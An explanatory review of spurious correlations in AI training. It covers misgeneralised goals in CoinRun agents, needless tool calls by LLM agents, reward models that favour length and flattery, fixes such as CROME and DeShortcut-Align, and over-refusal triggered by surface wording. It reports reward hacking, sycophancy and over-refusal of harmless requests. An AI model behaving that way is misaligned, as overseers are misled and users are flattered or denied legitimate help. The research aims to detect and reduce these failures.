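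Regret-based training also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels and some way to generate them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using new rewards. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, and their algorithm derived two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right end. After a person chose between two pictures representing the goals, further training raised the agent's success rate from the standard 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

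A readable policy can reveal the problem before anyone moves the goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about what is in view. The goal and the lava never moved in its training levels, and the tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout. Retraining on randomised levels fixed this. The method only works if the tree is small enough for a person to read.

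### Language-model agents that call the wrong tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for a similar failure in a language model that can search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from code. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. After training, they added the same cue to maths problems, where searching doesn't help. The table shows how often the model searched on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in training.

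| Cue | Searches with cue | Searches without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label imitating a web index | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower it if the answer was still right. Accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. A test that checked only answers would have given little sign of the needless searching, which affected two problems in five.

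The reverse experiment, with code-related cues on the maths problems, produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. If they are right, agents become more likely to form such shortcuts as they improve. But the study compares only two tasks, one that the agent learned and one that it didn't, and search and Python differ in other ways too. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

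To fix this, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that wasn't. On both sets of maths problems, searches with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, with no general loss of accuracy. Like moving the coin in training, the penalty works because an agent that follows the cue now gets a different reward from one that follows the task. The experiment is evidence of a spurious feature in a decision about tools, but only weak evidence of a wrong goal, because the agents did not pursue searching across many steps as the maze agents pursued a corner.

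## Reward models that score length and tone

The agent in CoinRun received a correct reward and still learned the wrong goal. With chatbots, the reward itself can be wrong, because no program can reliably check whether an answer is helpful. Developers instead collect human judgements of answers and train a network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a spurious feature raises those scores, this training rewards the chatbot for producing it.

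### From ranked pairs to a reward

Raters read a prompt $x$ with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the probability that raters prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

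Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_w$ is the answer the raters chose, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts are not directly comparable.

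Suppose that one answer in every pair is 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). Raters choose the longer one in 60% of pairs, because it more often contains the fact they need. If a reward model could use only length, it would add some amount $w$ for the extra 100 tokens, and its average loss would be

$$-0.6\log\sigma(w) - 0.4\log\sigma(-w).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, which gives $w = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The raters wanted facts, but the model also adds 0.41 to the score for 100 tokens of repetition. A real reward model can also use the facts, but length is much easier to detect.

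### Why optimisation makes the bias worse

The next step adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

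Here π is the trained model's distribution of answers, the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the original distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and β is the strength of optimisation. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the original model in the example produces short and long answers equally often, with the same content. With β = 1, long answers become 1.5 times as likely as short ones, so 60% of answers are long, the same share as in the raters' choices. With β = 10, they become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as likely, and 98% of answers are long. The raters only mildly favoured long answers, but the model now gives them almost every time, and its answers are no more informative than before.

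A classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes only on the pictures people give it, whereas a chatbot produces the answers that the reward model scores. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more common, and these can include kinds that were rare among the rated pairs, such as long answers without extra facts. In the rated pairs, longer answers tended to contain more facts, but padding is easier to produce than facts, so optimisation can itself break the correlation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way for models to get high scores without giving better answers.

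Shapira and colleagues also derive how much a given behaviour will change. Let $p_1$ be the share of original answers that show the behaviour and $p_0$ the share that don't. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ in these two groups, and $Z$ its average over all answers. Optimisation then changes the share by

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

For long answers at β = 10, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (57.7 − 1)/29.3 ≈ 0.48, the rise from 50% to 98%. If the original model almost never shows a behaviour, $p_1p_0$ is close to zero, and moderate optimisation changes little. But under strong optimisation, rare answers with extreme scores can dominate $m_1$, so a behaviour can become more common even if its average score is lower.

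### Measured flattery and length

Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on the reward.

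The bias may start with the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which people more often preferred answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's mistake. They have not tested whether the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as it should be if raters share the user's mistake.

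RLHF can also make answers longer than they need to be. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with a standard algorithm doubled the average length of the language model Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This improvement was comparable to or better than that from standard training, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

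Tests on fixed pairs can miss such failures. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compared reward models for mathematics. A standard one ranked 67.9% of test pairs correctly, and InfoRM, an earlier method meant to filter out irrelevant information, ranked 66.1% correctly. They then trained a language model against each reward model. Its accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.8% with the standard one but fell to 48.0% with InfoRM. During training, InfoRM's predicted scores diverged sharply from the language model's actual accuracy.

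### CROME: some edits must matter and others must not

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply the idea of the paired test to training. Their method, CROME, adds pairs in which a relevant quality differs and pairs in which only incidental features should count as different:

1. Show Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, a prompt and example answers, and have it list five qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
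2. Have it improve one quality of a rejected answer or worsen one quality of a preferred answer, with as few other changes as possible. Label the better version as preferred.
3. Put two answers to the same prompt under an unrelated question, and label them a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs that a conventionally trained reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. Train a new reward model on these pairs and the original ones.

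For example, step 2 might insert a false claim into an explanation of why the sky is blue, and the reward model must score this version lower. Step 3 might put both versions under a question about cooking pasta. Neither answers that question, so the reward model should not score either one higher for its length or formatting. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting only an answer's style, but such edits can change its content by accident. Pairing the answers with an unrelated question avoids this problem and doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features in advance.

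The loss has one term for ranked pairs and another for ties:

$$-\sum_{\text{ranked}} \log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log\sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big].$$

The tie term, whose weight λ is set to 1, is lowest when both scores are equal. If we add as many ties as there are ranked pairs to the length example, again with answers 100 tokens apart, the best value of $w$ falls from 0.41 to 0.20. It does not reach zero, because length is the only feature this imaginary model can use to explain the raters' choices. A model that can also detect facts could use those instead of length.

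Both answers in each tied pair are off-topic, so a reward model could ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The rewritten pairs don't fully prevent this, because improving an answer's clarity, for instance, can also change its length.

The table shows the share of pairs that three reward models, all trained from the language model Gemma-2-9B, ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other prompts to the training data. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench changes RewardBench's pairs with edits such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks.

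| Reward model | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that CROME beats RRM by up to 5.4 percentage points on average and 13.18 on safety. The three-run averages in the table give gains of 5.3 and 12.4. RRM was unusually weak on safety, where CROME leads the standard reward model by 9.7 points. In a version that scores answers one at a time instead of comparing two directly, CROME did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

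A developer who tested only on new pairs from the training source would have ranked CROME last, but on the reworded pairs it did best for 21 of 23 types of edit. Most of these edits affect both answers alike, so the longer answer usually stays longer. The test is therefore better evidence that CROME doesn't rely on surface form than that it has no length bias.

CROME slowed the harm from optimisation but did not stop it. In a test with harmful requests, moving from best-of-2 to best-of-32 selection raised the share that received a harmful answer from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME, and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model.

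### Two methods from 2026

Yang and colleagues try to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$, then encodes $h$ as a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. It computes the reward from the causal part alone, and a penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A decoder must reconstruct $h$ from both parts, so the encoder cannot discard information. Another small network is trained to predict the raters' choice from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

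Despite the names "causal" and "non-causal", this procedure does not determine which features make an answer good. If length predicts the raters' choices, the last step pushes it out of the non-causal part. The limit on the causal part removes length only if it adds little to the prediction beyond the other features.

The method nevertheless did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of the original data lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. They call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase only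 sounds agreeable and doesn't endorse any belief. A language model optimised on mathematics with CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the prompt instead. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to recover a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer. Each training prompt has four answers, three of them from different language models. Their styles vary but their subject is the same, so the decoder learns to use what they share. The squared error of the recovery, $s$, is then a measure of how far an answer strays from the prompt. CARP adds it to the usual loss:

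$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

If the preferred answer is closer to the prompt, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, and the reward model has to score that answer higher by a larger margin. In theory, the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

In 87.7% of cases, the decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. The error distinguished preferred from rejected answers no better than chance (48.7%), so it measures relevance to the prompt, not overall quality. On RewardBench, CARP raised accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for Lu and colleagues' version of RRM. With best-of-8 selection, answers became only about 3% shorter.

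Neither method uses a written list of qualities, but each still relies on a standard. CausalRM learns its standard from the raters, including any bias that predicts their choices well. CARP rewards closeness to the prompt, which is wrong when the model should refuse a harmful request. Its safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off in extreme cases. They also warn that CARP may reward false answers that stay on topic, and an answer that confirms a user's false belief can be both false and on topic.

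### When longer answers score lower

Yang and colleagues found that baseline reward models scored longer mathematical answers markedly lower, while CausalRM's average scores hardly varied with length. But the comparison mixes different problems, and harder problems may need longer solutions. Bradley-Terry scores for different problems aren't comparable, so the pattern doesn't prove that the baselines would score a short solution above a long one to the same problem.

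*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) compares 64 answers to the same prompt. Across five reward models, the correlation between score and length ranged from −0.02 to 0.30 on school mathematics and from −0.06 to 0.17 on general requests. The direction of the bias depends on the reward model and the task, so penalising length could worsen the bias of a model that already favours short answers.

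They also tested a published correction for length. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all general requests together. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models now gave longer answers lower scores. The comparison within prompts matters more because optimisation chooses among answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a different correction raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a new benchmark.

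### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with and without a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty barely changed either figure.

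A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models often give confident answers higher scores. With the length penalty, training then favors confidence instead of length. The experiment used one language model and one reward model. With four training runs per setting, the 41% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%.

In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the Llama experiment.

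Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. This holds even if testers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the outcome also depends on the language model that developers optimise. Testers need to examine answers produced after optimisation and measure features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, including CROME, reported enough of this evidence.

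### Who decides which qualities matter

In CROME, a language model chooses which qualities the reward model should reward, and the theory behind the method assumes that it chooses correctly. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, in place of Gemini. The reward model still beat RRM on RewardBench (85.2%) and reWordBench (67.9%), but its lead shrank by about half on RewardBench and by more than half on reWordBench. Gemma both chose the qualities and rewrote the answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two tasks. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google and may share biases that the swap would not reveal.

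Scoring answers against a list of qualities can still reward length indirectly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained a language model against written criteria. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer. Judges who did not use the criteria rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. This result came from a single training run, but one would expect the same kind of bias if a proposed list includes "thoroughness".

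A longer answer is sometimes better, since a detailed plan takes more words than a date. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, balancing the training data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. A variant that learned how much length should count for each prompt did better.

Agreement is likewise correct when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that applies only to answers agreeing with a false belief:

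$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the score of each agreeing answer is the smallest change that stops optimisation from making such agreement more common. They derived this correction but did not test it in training. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often only implied, and prior knowledge that the user's belief is false.

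A friendly tone is harder to classify because people may reasonably want it, but it can affect accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which five language models became about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs after being trained on warmer conversations without a reward model.

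## Language models that go by wording

Reward models can favour an answer for its length or tone. The language models they help to train can also rely on spurious features of a question, such as its grammatical pattern. In the training data, questions about one subject often share a grammatical pattern, so a model can learn to link the pattern with the subject.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a trained model that correctly answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" The model gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb.

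### How a sentence pattern becomes a cue

To extract such patterns from a dataset, a program labels every word with its part of speech, using 57 labels that distinguish, for example, a verb's base form from its past participle. It then looks for label sequences that recur often. A pattern τ is a spurious cue for a subject area $d$ if it is much more common there than in the dataset as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau).$$

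To control this relation, Shaib and colleagues built a training set from facts in Wikipedia, such as a city's country or a film's genre. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern and kept the wording neutral. A country fact, for instance, might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples, then tested whether the models could supply the last name in sentences of five kinds:

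- the exact training sentence;
- the same pattern with synonyms;
- the same pattern with antonyms;
- the same pattern filled with random words;
- a paraphrase with a different pattern.

They ran each test with the pattern that had accompanied that type of fact in training, and again with the pattern of another type, such as the genre pattern for a fact about Paris and France. The table gives accuracy for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (13 billion).

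| Test sentence | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Switching to another type's pattern cut accuracy by about half, and the larger model was no more robust. Substituting antonyms while keeping the usual pattern made almost no difference. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as syntax overriding meaning.

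The antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the antonym sentences says the subject is perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" with the object. The two opposites cancel out, so "France" is still a reasonable ending. The random-word result also counts against a purely grammatical explanation, because a model that used only the order of the parts of speech should have done about as well with random words as with the exact sentence. The models evidently needed familiar kinds of words too, and the nonsense question about Paris is more an exception than a typical case.

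Another problem is that the neutral wording doesn't specify which fact the sentence is about. One model, given Catalonia in the pattern for "is an instance of", answered "province" when the expected answer was "Spain". That answer fits the pattern and hardly contradicts the sentence. So the experiment is good evidence that models learn to link patterns with subjects, but weaker evidence that these links make them misread clear questions.

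A clearer example is an invariance failure by GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. When asked what the attitude of a cheerful social media post was *not*, the model answered "positive".

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using posts labelled by sentiment. For each model, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise, then replaced some words with synonyms. Accuracy was 85% on familiar and 48% on unfamiliar patterns for OLMo-2-7B, 69% and 36% for GPT-4o, and 33% on both for Llama-4-Maverick. But sorting patterns by whether the model answered correctly makes a gap likely, whatever caused the original errors. Shaib and colleagues add that they can't confirm GPT-4o and Llama-4 trained on this data, and that they tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

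### Planted features and three training methods

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers teach it to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious features in either 10% or 90% of the data for this stage. They compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters:

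- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

The tasks were school mathematics, answering questions about a document, and writing under constraints. The table shows average accuracy when 10% of the data was affected and when 90% was.

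| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain irrelevant words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Document: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Document: the answer is late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Document: the good answer is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
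| Writing: only three words allowed | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

(On two other writing tasks, most models scored close to zero at either level.)

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics, while SFT does better on documents. But most of these differences were already present with the planted feature at 10%, and the study has no runs without planted features for comparison. If robustness means losing little as the planted feature becomes more common, DPO was the most robust, never losing more than about 3 points. SFT had the highest scores on documents but also the two largest losses. These losses may have been larger because SFT changed the models more. It made three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO, and its learning rate was almost seven times as high.

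A planted feature did little harm when a model could copy it and still answer correctly, as with an unnecessary date. The worst losses came from "no answer", which is wrong whenever the document contains the answer. Safety training can similarly make a model refuse requests it should fulfil.

### Refusing for the wrong reason

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests when answering would help someone do harm. The core feature is the harm in the request. Sensitive words often accompany it in the training data, and so can the formatting markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A model that relies on these cues will refuse harmless requests that contain them, which researchers call over-refusal. It can also fail to refuse harmful requests when their surface form changes, as Shaib and colleagues found with OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o-mini.

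Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The correlation between the two errors across the models was −0.03, so a high rate of over-refusal was almost no help in predicting a model's safety. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%, so a model can keep both errors low.

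*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that over-refusal comes from the harmless wording in harmful training examples, which is what remains after removing the words that express the harm. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this remaining wording than the harmless requests they accepted.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked a reasoning model's refusals during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the refusals came to depend heavily on formatting. Over the next 60, this dependence weakened but over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers attribute to sensitive words. By then the reward was close to its maximum, so little signal remained to teach the model anything subtler. They connect this with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in image networks. Because refusals are much alike,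 a simple cue can earn nearly the full reward, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own answer.

### Finding and weakening the cues

Their method, DeShortcut-Align, looks for influential words and then trains the model on examples in which those words are harmless:

1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses, and replace one token at a time with a neutral placeholder.
2. Measure how much each replacement changes the probability of the refusal.
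3. Take the highest-scoring tokens, at most 15 and no more than half the request, and have GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them.
4. Add these requests to the training data, with helpful answers.
5. Also train the model to give the same safe answer when it can't attend to the formatting markers.

The score in step 2 for token $x_i$ is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log \pi(y_t \mid \tilde X^{(i)}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid X)\Big)\right|,$$

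where $X$ is the request, $\tilde X^{(i)}$ is the request with the token replaced, and $A$ is the set of positions in the refusal. Each probability π also takes into account the model's reasoning and the earlier part of the refusal. If a replacement lowers the average log-probability from −0.2 to −1.1, the token scores 0.9. A word can score high because it is a superficial trigger or because it expresses the harm, and the formula doesn't separate the two. The harmless requests in step 3 do that work, since they show the model that the word alone doesn't justify a refusal.

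Step 5 adds a second term to the usual loss, here for supervised training on harmful requests:

$$L(y \mid X) + \alpha\, L(y \mid X_{\text{cf}}).$$

$X_{\text{cf}}$ is the same input with the formatting hidden, $y$ is the safe answer, and α is 0.5.

The table compares the method with standard reinforcement learning on three models. "Resisted" is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, averaged over three benchmarks. The last column also counts harmless requests that received only partial help or an unwarranted warning.

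| Model | Training | Resisted, usual format | Resisted, format removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Standard | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| | DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | Standard | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42.3% |
| | DeShortcut-Align | 95.0% | 91.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 99.6% | 86.1% | 34.0% |
| | DeShortcut-Align | 98.3% | 92.9% | 18.7% |

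Over-refusal fell by roughly half in all three. Before any safety training, the 7B model refused only 1.7% of the harmless requests but resisted only 46.4% of the harmful ones.

The evidence on harmful requests is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that the loss from removing the format shrank by 44% in the 7B model, but this was because the score with the format fell, while the score without it stayed at 93.4%. In the other two models, the score without the format improved. With the supervised version, the share of harmful requests that the 7B model resisted on the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 84.8% to 76.0% in the usual format.

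Experiments with parts of the method show that much of its benefit comes from adding harmless requests at all. In supervised training without step 5, choosing the tokens at random lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, and choosing them by score lowered it to 28.0%. Under reinforcement learning, adding the harmless requests without step 5 made the model more dependent on formatting than standard training did, with a loss of 12.9 points when the format was removed, compared with 6.5. Reducing the model's reliance on one cue had increased its reliance on another, as Lamparth and colleagues found with reward models.

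Liu and colleagues state several limits of their work. They address only words and formatting, although a model could also use the position of a phrase, the style of a response or some peculiarity of a dataset. Their method scores tokens one at a time, so it can miss cues that consist of several words or depend on context. They tested only open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, and don't know whether the results extend to much larger models or to models that process images.

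### Larger and newer models

Larger models handle some surface cues better. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on paraphrases with the usual pattern rose from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest models were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the text before a question, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens from that text. The largest had 13 billion parameters, so this trend may not continue in today's leading models.

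*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example answers. All three had clearly learned accidental correlations in that data, and the smallest overfit to them most consistently. In Shuieh and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%, when it was trained through SFT to reply "no answer".

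It is also unclear whether larger models rely less on wording when they refuse requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that models tended to refuse and replaced the word most associated with refusal with a milder synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 14.5 percentage points in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 28.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B. But the smaller model had originally refused far fewer of the requests. As a share of the original refusals, the reduction was 44% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one, so which model appears more sensitive to wording depends on the measure used.

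Newer versions are not always better. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal on one benchmark rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% throughout. They conclude that post-training matters more than size or architecture, although they compared only a few generations. None of these refusal studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

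### Evidence that a refusal depends on harm

A model that refuses most harmful requests may be responding to the harm or only to the wording, so a tester needs the paired test, in which some edits change the harm and others change only the wording. Liu and colleagues ran the first half of this test by writing a harmless partner for each of 150 harmful requests, keeping its sensitive words. The 7B model with standard training resisted 148 of the harmful requests but also refused 142 of the harmless ones, so it handled at most 8 pairs correctly. With DeShortcut-Align, it resisted 147 and refused 49, so it handled at least 98 pairs correctly. However, the same procedure produced both the harmless partners and the DeShortcut-Align training data, so requests from an independent source would be a fairer test.

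The other half requires rewordings that leave the request unchanged, and it is hard to verify that they do. Zhang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check whether their edited harmless requests still asked for the same thing, and only 33% passed. On those requests, the synonym still lowered refusals by 5 to 19 points in the eight models they tested, so wording matters, but less than the full results suggest. They checked meaning only with language models and name human review as the next step.

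They also recommend controlling the vocabulary of safety tests, because a benchmark's refusal rate depends partly on its wording. A thorough test would do this for harmful and harmless requests, report errors on both, and vary cues that the training did not target.

Zhang and colleagues found a signal inside language models that rises and falls with refusal. It separated safe from unsafe requests with an AUC of at least 0.94 on pairs that often shared the word "kill". The models therefore represented the context of the word, much as the Waterbirds networks had learned the bird, but changing a single word could change whether they refused.
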